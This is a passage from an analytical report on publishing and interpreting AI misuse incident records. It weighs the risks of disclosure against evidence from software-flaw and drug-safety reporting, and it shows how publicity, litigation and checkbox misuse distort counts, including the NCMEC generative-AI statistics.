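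Their conclusion may not hold for misuse records, which usually have much less technical detail than a research paper. A record also describes something an attacker has already done, so at least one attacker knows the method. But a collector can still use the conditions behind their conclusion by asking whether a fix exists, how quickly it would spread, and whether attackers would have learned the method anyway.

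Suppose the bail fraudster found a way past the cloning service's consent check. The company can fix the check and protect everyone at once, but until it does, a public explanation of the method would mainly help other fraudsters. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues favor much more reporting of AI incidents, but they still warn that sharing active misuse threats before they are fixed is dangerous. After the fix, the explanation is much safer to publish, unless competing services have the same weakness. In that case, publishing it would warn those companies but also show fraudsters where to try next.

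There is a strong case for publishing records of scams that imitate a relative's voice. No software patch can stop these scams. The best defense is a habit, such as hanging up and calling back on a known number, which spreads slowly because each family has to learn it. A slow fix is normally a reason for caution about publishing, but many fraudsters already know the idea, while some bank clerks and grandparents have yet to hear of it. Keeping it out of a database would therefore protect hardly anyone.

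The name of the AI system is a harder field to judge, because the risk of publishing it varies from record to record. If an offender used a famous chatbot, imitators learn almost nothing from its name. But the students in Almendralejo needed a particular kind of app, and the name of one may be all that a teenager with no technical skill is missing. Regulators and app stores also need that name to remove the app.

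How much a published record helps an attacker depends largely on the attacker's skill. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. A state espionage group with its own researchers would learn little from most records. An amateur who can't program may be unable to use an outline of a method but could run a finished program. AI agents have probably extended this zone to less skilled people, since an agent can turn an outline into working code for them. An outline that was fairly safe to publish in 2020 may therefore be riskier to publish now.

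Information about how investigators caught a culprit can help staff at other companies look for the same signs, but it can also help offenders avoid them. Shevlane and Dafoe cite Grover, a system that University of Washington researchers built to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. When the researchers removed every article their detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless they trained the detector on many of them. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way. Listing the exact signals behind an account ban would create a similar problem, but writing "staff noticed repeated requests" would reveal much less.

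Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher deciding whether to publish shouldn't count the fact that others have published similar work, or soon will, and should ask instead which decision would be best if the whole field adopted it. This is also good advice for a database editor who might include a harmful prompt because it is already public, when only one obscure website has printed it. Every database that copies the prompt brings it to more people. The advice is less convincing for a fraud that every national newspaper has described, since no editor can withdraw those articles.

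### What happened after people published software flaws

The best measurements come from computer security, where researchers have counted attacks before and after a flaw became public. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users. They recorded traffic during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, and checked it for known signs of attack on 328 flaws. For each period, they classified each flaw as secret, public without a patch, or public with a patch. They recorded attempts to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws.

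Arora and colleagues first compared how attacks changed for public flaws and for secret ones. They found that publication added 0.74 attacks a day and that a patch for a public flaw removed 0.48. However, one entry in their table appears to have the wrong sign. Attacks on public flaws without a patch fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between two periods in January 2003, but the table lists this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the entry reduces the average effect of publication to about 0.25 attacks a day and eliminates the benefit of a patch.

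A separate regression, which does not rely on that table, compares attacks on the same flaw at different times. It estimates that a decoy computer received about 0.11 more attacks a day on a flaw after publication, and a further 0.17 once a patch was available. A third model, which accounts for the time since publication, also shows attacks rising after publication, but falling sharply after a patch for a known flaw. All three methods indicate that publication increased attacks, but their estimates of the increase differ, as do their results for patches.

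Attackers can learn from patches, because a programmer can study what changed and work out what was wrong. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but 16 days after one was published with a patch. A misuse record could help attackers in the same way if it explained exactly how a company had changed its safeguards, since another company's service might still lack the change.

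Arora and colleagues counted attempted attacks but didn't measure the resulting losses. Damage can fall even while attacks increase, if enough people have installed the patch. Honeypots also mostly attract simple attacks aimed at any computer within reach, so they may miss more sophisticated attacks aimed at a particular organization.

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) searched for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it becomes public. They used the security company Symantec's records of programs downloaded on 11 million real computers, including malicious programs that nobody had recognized at the time. They found 18 flaws exploited this way, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average. After the flaws were disclosed, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

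That range is not a good estimate of how much attackers learn from publication. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and detections by antivirus software afterwards, which are different measures. Also, every flaw in their sample was already being exploited before disclosure. Fifteen of the 18 had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines. Attackers who want to keep a flaw secret have a reason to use it sparingly until it is disclosed, so some of the increase may come from the original attackers, who already knew the method.

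Attackers who expect publication may speed up their attacks beforehand. In 2011, hackers sent the file used against the security company RSA to 15 organizations during the two weeks before the flaw it exploited became public. Bilge and Dumitras interpret this as an attempt to use the flaw as much as possible while it still worked. A fraudster who knew that a database was about to describe a scheme could do the same.

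Other criminals also exploit software flaws after disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras found that, among flaws that attackers began exploiting only after disclosure, 42% were attacked within 30 days. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares fully public disclosure with disclosure through more limited channels. Full disclosure led to earlier first attacks, faster spread and attacks on a larger share of potential targets. Course notes for Temple University's *MIS 9003*, which appear to describe the same research, add that the total number of attacks did not change. The flaws also lost their usefulness to attackers sooner, so a delay would help only if defenders used the extra time.

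This evidence applies best to the most specific parts of a misuse record. An attacker can learn exactly what to exploit from a published software flaw, or from a record that describes a working way past a consent check. The evidence is much less relevant to a sentence explaining that fraudsters clone voices. None of these studies measured how much an AI misuse database helps attackers, and neither did the studies of incident records by Richards, Allmendinger and their colleagues. The size of that effect, and whether it is large enough to detect, remains a matter of judgment.

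### How AI has changed the speed of attacks

The attackers in those studies had to write their own programs or get them from someone else. AI agents can now do much of that work. In one test, two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the British government's AI Security Institute. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on 1 December 2026. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and wanted organizations to install patches within hours.

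That deadline is far shorter than the honeypots' 16-day and 40-day averages would suggest. But it reflects how soon officials think attacks could begin, not how soon they do. The older figures also come from different flaws and different kinds of computers, so they can't be used to calculate how much time defenders have lost to AI.

Reports of real attacks are more mixed. In early November, officials said that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both statements can be true, because an attacker can use AI to look for old mistakes, such as a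 forgotten access key, without exploiting any newly discovered flaw.

The NCSC saw attackers exploiting old mistakes and no new weaknesses. They used software designed for authorized security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agency said that standard security practice would prevent nearly all of these attacks. An earlier NCSC assessment had forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing methods.

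The November finding is reassuring about publishing ideas and general outlines. If attackers succeed with familiar methods, they learn little from a database that describes those methods, and a careless organization may read it and decide to protect itself. The finding is less reassuring about usable material, because ready-made tools originally intended for defenders made familiar attacks cheaper and faster. A public record that included a tested prompt or a working program could do the same on a smaller scale.

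The NCSC's announcement named six of the tools, which could lead a few more attackers to try them. But defenders need to know what to look for, and attackers would have gained little from the name of the most prominent tool, because the FBI had already warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

The finding is limited to break-ins and doesn't cover voice fraud or fake sexual images. It is also based on attacks that somebody noticed, and Martin reports that the current tools are "noisy" and easy to detect. The agency would be less likely to learn of a quieter, more original attack. The December test result is another reason not to assume that attackers will keep using familiar methods.

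AI may also affect who can act on a record first. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet reliable enough. An attacker's AI agent could try a method the day it is published, while a bank might need weeks to change its procedures and train its staff.

### Comparing harm prevented with harm added

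A collector can estimate how much harm publishing each field would prevent and how much it would add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful structure for this. It calculates the expected harm from a type of attack using the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The paper applies this method to the help attackers get from AI systems, but publishing a record could change the same quantities.

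A simplified version for fraud is:

- Harm prevented = yearly losses × share of frauds that people prevent because of the field
- Harm added = offenders who would learn the information only from the record × extra successful frauds by each × loss per fraud

The collector publishes the field if the first figure is larger. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 200 offenders together commit 500 successful bail frauds a year with cloned voices, and each victim loses $9,000, for a total of $4.5 million. The collector is deciding whether to publish a plain description of the scam and, separately, whether to publish a technical note explaining how the fraudster got past the consent check.

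| | Plain description | Way past the consent check |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds prevented | 2%, or 10 | 1%, or 5 |
| Harm prevented | $90,000 | $45,000 |
| Offenders who learn it only from the record | 1%, or 2 | 20%, or 40 |
| Extra successful frauds by each | 1 | 2 |
| Harm added | $18,000 | $720,000 |
| Net effect of publishing | $72,000 less harm | $675,000 more harm |

The description prevents more fraud because families and bank staff can act on it. The technical note is useful mainly to other voice-cloning companies, which could use it to check their own services. Given these numbers, the collector should publish the description and keep the note out of the public record.

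Doubling any of the inputs to the harm added would double the result, so the important question is how wrong each estimate could be. The next table changes one input at a time for the technical note, again using invented ranges:

| Input | Range | Harm prevented | Harm added | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frauds prevented | 0.5% to 3% | $22,500 to $135,000 | $720,000 | Always withhold |
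| Extra frauds by each offender | 0.5 to 4 | $45,000 | $180,000 to $1.44 million | Always withhold |
| Offenders who learn it only from the record | 0.5% to 60% | $45,000 | $18,000 to $2.16 million | Depends on the estimate |

The decision depends only on the last input, the share of the 200 offenders who would learn the method only from the record. The two sides balance when that share is 1.25%, or 2.5 offenders. The loss per fraud doesn't affect the decision because it multiplies both sides equally.

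This input has the widest range because little is known about what offenders already know. Almost nobody would need the database to find a method that is circulating in criminal chat groups, but if only one fraudster had discovered it, most of the others would learn something new. Experts also find such numbers hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists how AI would change the risk from one type of attack, and the specialists' answers varied much more for quantities such as the number of attackers than for the chance of success.

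A collector could narrow the range by asking the company how many unrelated accounts had already tried the same method, or by asking investigators whether it was for sale on criminal forums. Either answer would help more than a more precise figure for the average loss.

The calculation has two weaknesses. It considers each field separately, although a service's name and a note that its consent check was weak could help a fraudster much more together than apart. It also leaves out benefits other than preventing this fraud, such as showing that a company ignored earlier warnings. A collector might reasonably publish a field that adds a little risk if it reveals serious negligence.

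When the estimates are very uncertain, the order of decisions matters. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that an organization can release information later but can't take it back. For the bail fraud, the collector could publish the description immediately and withhold the technical note until the cloning company, and any competitors with the same weakness, had fixed their consent checks. The note should then enable almost no extra frauds.

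## Does publishing change what gets reported?

Publishing misuse records can raise or lower the number of reports people send in, even when the amount of misuse stays the same. Drug regulators have seen a safety warning increase reports about a medicine many times over, although most warnings seem to have little effect on reporting. Doctors never report most side effects. AI misuse databases have similar problems, and they also depend on companies that fear being sued over what they write down.

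### Why publicity raises some counts and lowers others

Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, describe the steps between a harmful event and a database entry. Somebody has to recognize the event, decide to report it, and code it in terms that analysts can search for. Publicity can affect every step. Suppose a television program about cloned voices airs a month after the invented bail fraud. The mother realizes only then that software could have made the call. A local reporter who would have ignored a telephone scam now wants to interview her, and the police officer who takes her complaint ticks a box for AI. The program had no effect on the fraud itself, but the fraud might not have been recorded as AI misuse if the program hadn't aired.

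Lawyers and legislators can also increase the number of reports. Lawyers looking for clients give people a reason to come forward, and the risk of a fine for missing a report gives companies a reason to submit doubtful cases too. Some reports arrive late and in bulk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received 26,000 reports about the smoking-cessation drug varenicline in one quarter, according to Moore, Morrow and colleagues (2020), in *US Food and Drug Administration Safety Advisories and Reporting*. The events had happened earlier, but the manufacturer had not reported them properly, so anyone who looked only at the dates of receipt could have mistaken the backlog for a sudden rise in harm.

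Others report less when they expect publicity. A company may fear bad press or a lawsuit, and a bank may not want customers to know how easily a fraudster moved their money. A student whose classmates made fake nudes of her may not want any public record, even one without her name, because people at her school would recognize the case.

A harm can also become too familiar to report. Moore and colleagues raise this possibility for doctors, who may see little point in reporting a side effect that is already well documented. Journalists have a similar reason to skip a voice-cloning scam that resembles many they have already covered. Public AI databases rely on news coverage, so they could add fewer records of these scams even as the scams become more common.

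Publicity may even change the harm itself. In 2007, New Zealand pharmacies began switching to a reformulated thyroid tablet with the same active ingredient but different inactive ingredients, color and taste. Reports of side effects rose from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months. *The Nocebo Effect* discusses this as a possible nocebo response, in which people develop symptoms because they expect a treatment to harm them. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found that reports about a generic antidepressant in New Zealand rose after television news covered patients' complaints. *Bad news* (Faasse, Porsius and colleagues, 2017) linked some reported reactions to the vaccine Gardasil to news coverage and internet searches rather than to the vaccination itself.

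Expecting a fraud can't cause one, but a news story about fraud can inspire imitators. If reports rise after publicity, the count alone therefore can't show whether more people recognized the crime or more people committed it.

### How much goes unreported

To estimate how many drug reactions go unreported, researchers can search intensively for cases, for example in a hospital, and check which ones reached the regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries that allowed this comparison. In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. The rate was only somewhat lower for serious reactions, with a median of 85% across 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

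The share of reactions that doctors report varies too much for analysts to correct every count in the same way. If it were always 6%, they could multiply each count by about 17 and get a good estimate. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) compared the number of reports in the FDA's database with the number of events expected from each drug's use. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share reported ranged from roughly 0.01% to 44%, depending on the drug and the event. Some other drugs had more reports than expected events, which suggests that the expected numbers were rough too.

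*Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA* (McAdams, Staffa and Dal Pan, 2008) examined one reaction to statins, a severe muscle breakdown called rhabdomyolysis. It used a population study to estimate how many people had gone to hospital with the condition, then compared that estimate with the number of reports the FDA had received. The FDA had received reports of about 5% of the cases linked to atorvastatin and 31% of those linked to cerivastatin. If the two drugs had caused equal numbers of cases, cerivastatin would still have had about six times as many reports.

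Publicity explains part of the gap. After a letter warned doctors about cerivastatin, the share of its cases reported to the FDA rose from 14.8% to 35.0%. The warning made the cerivastatin count more accurate but comparisons with other statins less accurate. Heavy press coverage of one chatbot could similarly bring more of that chatbot's real cases into an AI database while its competitors' cases went unreported.

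*Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* (Ishaqui, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of why health workers don't report adverse reactions. All 44 found gaps in knowledge or training. Thirty found fear of blame, legal trouble, reputational damage or breaches of confidentiality, 21 found a lack of time, and 18 found a lack of feedback after reporting. These are counts of the studies that found each barrier, not of the reports it prevented. But fear is not the only obstacle, and promising confidentiality won't help health workers who don't know where to send a report.

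Measuring the same gap for AI misuse would require something like a large random survey asking people about scams and fake images, then a check of which cases had reached a database. The survey would still miss victims who never realized that a caller's voice was synthetic.

### How publicity distorts comparisons between products

Because drug reports don't include exposure, regulators often compare them with other reports. One common measure is the *reporting odds ratio*, which shows whether people report an event more often with one product than with the others in the same database. It uses four counts, with invented numbers here:

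| | Reports of the event | Reports of all other events |
|---|---|---|
| The product | a = 10 | b = 990 |
| All other products | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 |

The formula is (a/b)/(c/d). In this example, both 10/990 and 1,000/99,000 come to about 0.0101, so the ratio is 1 and the event makes up the same share of reports about this product as of reports about the others. Suppose publicity then prompts patients to file 30 more reports of this event with this product. The ratio rises to 4 because a is now 40, even though the product is no more dangerous than before.

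The same arithmetic applies if the product is a named AI model and the event is fraud. At first, 10 of the 1,000 reports about the model concern fraud, the same 1% as for all other models. A newspaper then runs a series on fraudsters who use this model, and 30 readers send in cases they would not otherwise have reported. The ratio rises to 4. Someone who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that the model had unusually weak safeguards or that fraudsters had started to prefer it.

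Publicity distorts the ratio when it links a particular product with a particular harm. If a campaign about AI fraud in general instead quadrupled the fraud reports for every model, a would be 40 and c would be 4,000, and the ratio would stay at 1. It would also stay at 1 if a scandal multiplied every kind of report about one model equally. All three kinds of publicity distort raw counts, so the ratio is often the better measure.

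This method is harder to apply to AI misuse than to medicines because many misuse records don't name a model. An analyst would have to leave those records out, and the remaining ones probably overrepresent famous products, since a victim who has heard of only one chatbot may well name that one.

### What happened after drug-safety alerts

The clearest jump in reports was in France. Its national database had no reports of heart-valve disease with pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease, until regulators issued a safety alert, after which it received 63. Five of those cases had occurred before the alert, so the alert evidently prompted some doctors to report old cases. Other doctors may have started checking their patients' hearts.

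In France, attention to a problem with one drug also spread to related drugs. After the manufacturer withdrew cerivastatin, reports of rhabdomyolysis (muscle breakdown) with other statins rose from 25 to 63, and their reporting odds ratio rose from 5.8 to 9.4. After an alert about tuberculosis with infliximab, a drug for inflammatory diseases, reports rose from two to seven, but the ratio fell from 1,500 to 430. Both infliximab ratios are imprecise because there were so few reports.

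Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, looked for a general pattern in the FDA's database. They chose 100 drugs with an FDA alert and compared reports from the two quarters before the alert with reports from the two quarters after. As a control, they assigned a sham alert, dated five quarters before the real one, to the 43 drugs that had been on the market long enough.

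Reports rose by at least 1% after 21 of the 43 real alerts and 25 of the 43 sham ones. The paper's abstract presents these figures as if they were out of 100, but the results section shows that they are out of 43. Reports rose by at least 50% after seven real alerts and seven sham ones. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that alerts had little effect overall, although they found large rises for a few drugs. For example, reports linking varenicline to suicidal thoughts and behavior rose by about 1,000% in the short term.

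The sham dates are not a perfect control. When Hoffman and colleagues used longer periods of four quarters, the period after the sham date was the year before the real alert. Worries about the drug may already have been growing then, and reports from that year may have contributed to the FDA's decision to act. For the side effects named in the alerts, reports typically rose by 59% after the sham date and fell by 5% after the real one. No alert was issued on the sham date, so something else must have increased the earlier reports, and it could have hidden an effect of the real alerts. Four of the five researchers also worked for the company that funded the study, which analyzed FDA reports.

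A smaller study reached a similar result. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* (Ravindra Reddy, Viswam and colleagues, 2019) compared four quarters before and after alerts or label changes for 31 drugs. Reports rose for 11 drugs and fell or stayed level for 20. The reporting odds ratio rose for 14 and fell for 17. Neither change was statistically significant.

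Moore and colleagues examined 16 FDA advisories on problems that regulators in Britain, Canada and Australia had not previously warned about. They measured how prominent the side effect was among all reports about the drug, then compared the year after the advisory with the two years before. Seven advisories had no significant effect, three had small ones, and two were impossible to assess. The other four had large ones:

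| Drug and side effect | Reports in the two years before | Reports in the year after | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioglitazone, bladder cancer | 63 | 1,351 | 40.6 |
| Canagliflozin, bone fractures | 4 | 44 | 20.0 |
| Topiramate, cleft palate | 16 | 38 | 5.2 |
| Olmesartan, poor absorption of food | 63 | 69 | 3.9 |

Bladder cancer went from 9% of all reports about pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, to 80%.

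All these results can be true together. Suppose 31 drugs have 100 reports each, and an alert multiplies reports tenfold for three of them but has no effect on the rest. The total rises from 3,100 to 5,800, but the number of reports for the typical drug doesn't change. Both Hoffman and Ravindra Reddy's teams used statistical tests that rank the changes by size, so a fortyfold rise counts for little more than a twofold one. Such tests detect a general shift well but are poor at detecting very large rises for a few drugs. Ravindra Reddy and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that this bias doesn't exist in the FDA's database. Their results support only the weaker claim that there was no consistent effect across the 31 drugs.

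Publicity can also produce reports about a danger that isn't real. In the World Health Organization's database, Fusaroli and colleagues found one report of autism with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine up to 1998. In 1999 there were 42, compared with 0.4 expected from the rest of the database. The surge followed a fraudulent paper, later retracted, that claimed the vaccine caused autism. A false rumor that a particular photo app made fake nudes could similarly fill a misuse database with false reports, unless editors checked the evidence for each case.

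Judging by the drug evidence, an AI database's editors should not correct every count by the same amount after a burst of publicity, because most bursts may have no effect while one may multiply the reports by forty. Moore and colleagues recommend judging each rise separately. An editor could do that by reading the new reports to see when the events happened and how people came to recognize them.

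### Reports that come from lawsuits

Pioglitazone later faced more than 10,000 lawsuits over bladder cancer, which its makers settled for $2.4 billion in 2015. Drug companies often argue in court that lawyers' advertisements have inflated the number of reports. Tippett and Chen tested this in *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?* (2020), using 412,901 FDA reports on 28 groups of drugs and 53,765 national television broadcasts of these advertisements, all from the year to June 2016.

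The researchers found no significant link between the number of advertisements and the number of reports in the following week. Advertising about the blood thinner Xarelto, for example, peaked in late 2015 and then fell sharply, while reports stayed almost flat. By contrast, an FDA safety action was associated with about 19% more reports the next week, and press coverage with about 9% more. Reports also rose with Google searches for the drug. But these factors together explained less than 4% of the variation in weekly reports.

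Tippett and Chen followed the drugs for only one year, and lawyers had already begun advertising against some of them. A study like this can show that reports don't rise and fall with the weekly volume of advertisements, but not how many reports there would have been without any lawsuits.

Lawyers themselves submitted only 6% of the reports, and 0.6% for the typical group of drugs, but 68% for testosterone. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes a letter in which Monica Muñoz and Gerald Dal Pan of the FDA classified 65% of the 27,918 reports on metoclopramide, a drug for stomach problems, as connected with litigation. They also noticed that litigation reports peaked after well-publicized regulatory actions.

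Muñoz and Dal Pan searched the FDA's database twice for signals, meaning events that people reported unusually often with a drug, once with the litigation reports and once without them. Together, the searches found 209,198 signals. About 90% appeared in both searches, but about 4%, or more than 8,000, appeared only when the litigation reports were excluded. Many of these concerned kidney disease.

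A flood of reports about one AI model can hide a signal about another by raising the baseline used for comparison. Suppose a little-known model has 20 fraud reports and 980 others, while all other models have 1,000 fraud reports and 99,000 others. The little-known model's reporting odds ratio is about 2, which might prompt an investigation. A lawsuit against a famous competitor then brings in 1,500 more fraud reports about that competitor. The little-known model's ratio falls to about 0.8, which no longer suggests a problem.

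This kind of masking can last for years. Fusaroli and colleagues found that statin reports made up so much of the data on rhabdomyolysis that they hid a signal for the antidepressant venlafaxine until 2010. Without them, the signal would have been visible in 2003.

### Why companies avoid writing incidents down

The risk of lawsuits can also deter reports, and McGregor considers it a major reason companies don't share incidents. A person who sues over a defective product has to show harm, and an incident record by definition describes a harm. Courts can make a company hand over its internal incident records during a lawsuit.

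McGregor thinks the risk is growing. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. Companies still collect user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in their models, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". These contain some of the same information as incident reports but don't label anything an incident or a harm.

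McGregor, who has spent years asking companies for data, is arguing from incentives. The argument fits what Ishaqui and colleagues found among health workers, but McGregor doesn't measure how many incidents companies fail to write down. Cost, customers' privacy and secrecy from competitors could also explain the companies' silence.

The argument is probably stronger for malfunctions than for misuse. A company that reports its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice is describing its own product's failure, but a company that reports catching foreign spies using its chatbot can present itself as a defender. This may be partly why AI companies publish threat reports. Misuse files become risky for a company when they show that staff knew about a danger and did too little. For example, a victim's lawyer would want to see OpenAI's file on the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

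News attention has a more direct effect on the public AI databases, which get most of their cases from the press. It also influences where editors look, as it did with Kosovo. Editors of the AI Incident Database add further articles about an event to its existing record, so heavy coverage of one event doesn't inflate the incident count. But the count rises when publicity brings in many separate incidents that nobody would otherwise have submitted.

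### Would confidentiality, legal protection or better records help?

Confidentiality would do the most to encourage victims to report. The mother in the bail fraud might talk to a database's staff if she knew that neighbors would never read her name. But the FDA removes personal data before it releases its reports, and many drug reactions still go unreported. Ignorance and lack of time would remain obstacles even if nobody felt afraid. Confidentiality also protects companies less than it appears to, because a promise not to publish a company's report doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy.

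Legal protection would address that problem more directly. McGregor suggests that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. Engineers could then fix the weaknesses without circulating a document that assigns blame. This may make products safer, but it wouldn't give outsiders anything to study.

McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, because officials and companies already share information about software flaws and generally think both sides benefit. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as "misuse" and create a path to federal reporting. Starting with security would cover intrusions like the espionage campaign Anthropic described, but it could leave out cloned voices and fake nudes, which make up much of the misuse in public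 databases.

McGregor also wants AI companies to copy aviation, where people report failures because they expect the system to prevent a repeat, not to punish them. That could work for an engineer who admits to missing a warning sign. Broad immunity for companies would be harder to justify, since Allmendinger and colleagues credit courts, regulators and the press with forcing several companies to improve after incidents. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but still let them sue and obtain the underlying facts. Companies would gain less from this rule than from broad immunity, so it would encourage fewer of them to report.

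Recording who sent each report is easier and doesn't require a new law. The FDA already does this, so Tippett and Chen could count the lawyers' reports, and they say analysts can easily remove them. Removing them would make a large difference for testosterone. But it would have changed little for pioglitazone, because Moore and colleagues found only two reports marked as connected with litigation in the year after the warning. If a patient hears about a side effect from an advertisement and tells a doctor, the database records the report as the doctor's.

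Operators of a misuse database could therefore also ask people why they are reporting now, and offer answers such as a news story, a lawyer's advice or a legal duty. The answers would be incomplete, because people forget where they heard something and may not want to mention a lawyer. Operators should also record the dates of both the event and the report, so that analysts can see when publicity has brought in old cases, as it did with pergolide.

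Analysts would also need to apply any correction to reports about every model. In the earlier example, a named model had 40 fraud reports, 30 of them prompted by a newspaper series. Removing those 30 lowers its reporting odds ratio from 4 back to 1. But suppose news stories had also prompted 500 of the 1,000 fraud reports about other models. Removing those as well would raise the ratio to 2, which is high enough to justify a closer look at the named model.

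## Can the number of records show whether misuse is rising?

The number of records alone can't show whether misuse is rising, because it also grows when more people use AI and when journalists, companies or editors record a larger share of cases. The press has twice treated such numbers as evidence of a surge, first in AI-made images of child sexual abuse and then in deepfake fraud. Both kinds of misuse probably increased, but those numbers didn't measure the increase.

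### What a count is made of

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use a system, how often that use causes harm, and how likely somebody is to record the harm. In a simple case, the count is the product of the three:

Records = amount of use × harm per use × chance of being recorded

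The following table applies this to fraudulent calls with cloned voices. All the numbers are invented, and the last three columns are alternative versions of the second year.

| | First year | More calls | More convincing calls | More recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with cloned voices | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that succeed | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Successful frauds | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
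| Share recorded | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Records | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The database grows from 20 records to 40 in every version. In the last version, the amount of fraud hasn't changed, and stimulated reporting alone could explain the rise in records.

The table also shows that "rising misuse" can mean either more victims or a higher success rate per call. If fraudsters make twice as many calls with the same success rate, the number of victims doubles. The police need to know the number of victims, while a company testing its safeguards needs the success rate. The two can move in opposite directions. If calls tripled and the success rate halved, there would be 50% more victims.

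A database that records only a small share of incidents can still show a trend if that share stays the same. If it catches 2% of frauds every year, its count will double only when frauds double. But the share is unlikely to stay the same in a database that depends on news coverage and volunteers. The AI Incident Database added 108 records between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton, and 148 between May and July, a rise of 37%. Both batches include older events, so the rise partly reflects when editors added them. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions to the database, so the total could change if a few of them had more free time one month.

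Records also differ in how much harm they cover. One entry in the OECD's monitor, *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), combines $893 million of losses in the United States with £1.28 billion of fraud in Britain and a trend in African online gambling. It counts as one incident, the same as a record of one grandmother losing her savings.

Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed general stories and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, matching records rose from two to 12, while the estimated number of harms in them rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that increase came from two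 records about chatbots in general, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

Comparisons between companies have a similar flaw. TIME notes that the largest AI companies appear most often in incident reports, which is unsurprising given their large market share.

### The "Generative AI" checkbox

The most serious misreading so far involved the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Its reporting form has a "Generative AI" box, which the technical instructions tell companies to tick for a file believed to contain AI-generated content. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material) that companies meant different things by it. One company might tick the box because a user had made a new image with AI. Another might tick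 it because a user had typed a request for such an image, or because staff had found an old photograph of a real child in the data they were collecting to train a model.

NCMEC received 4,700 of these reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. The New York Times published the newest figure in July 2025, in an article that also ran in The Star as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025). The article began with the words "A new flood of child sexual abuse material created by artificial intelligence". Engadget's *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet* (2025) went further and described all 485,000 as reports of AI-generated material. A press release for a Senate bill then cited the Times article as evidence that such material was spreading at an alarming rate.

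Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports. Nobody outside the company seems to have known what they contained until 29 January 2026, when Bloomberg reported that Amazon had found child sexual abuse material in data gathered to improve its AI models (Bloomberg Government, *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data*, 2026). A fuller version, The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), quotes a spokesperson as saying that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had compared files with a list of "hashes", digital fingerprints of known abuse images of real victims. At least 78% of the 485,000 reports therefore did not concern AI-generated images.

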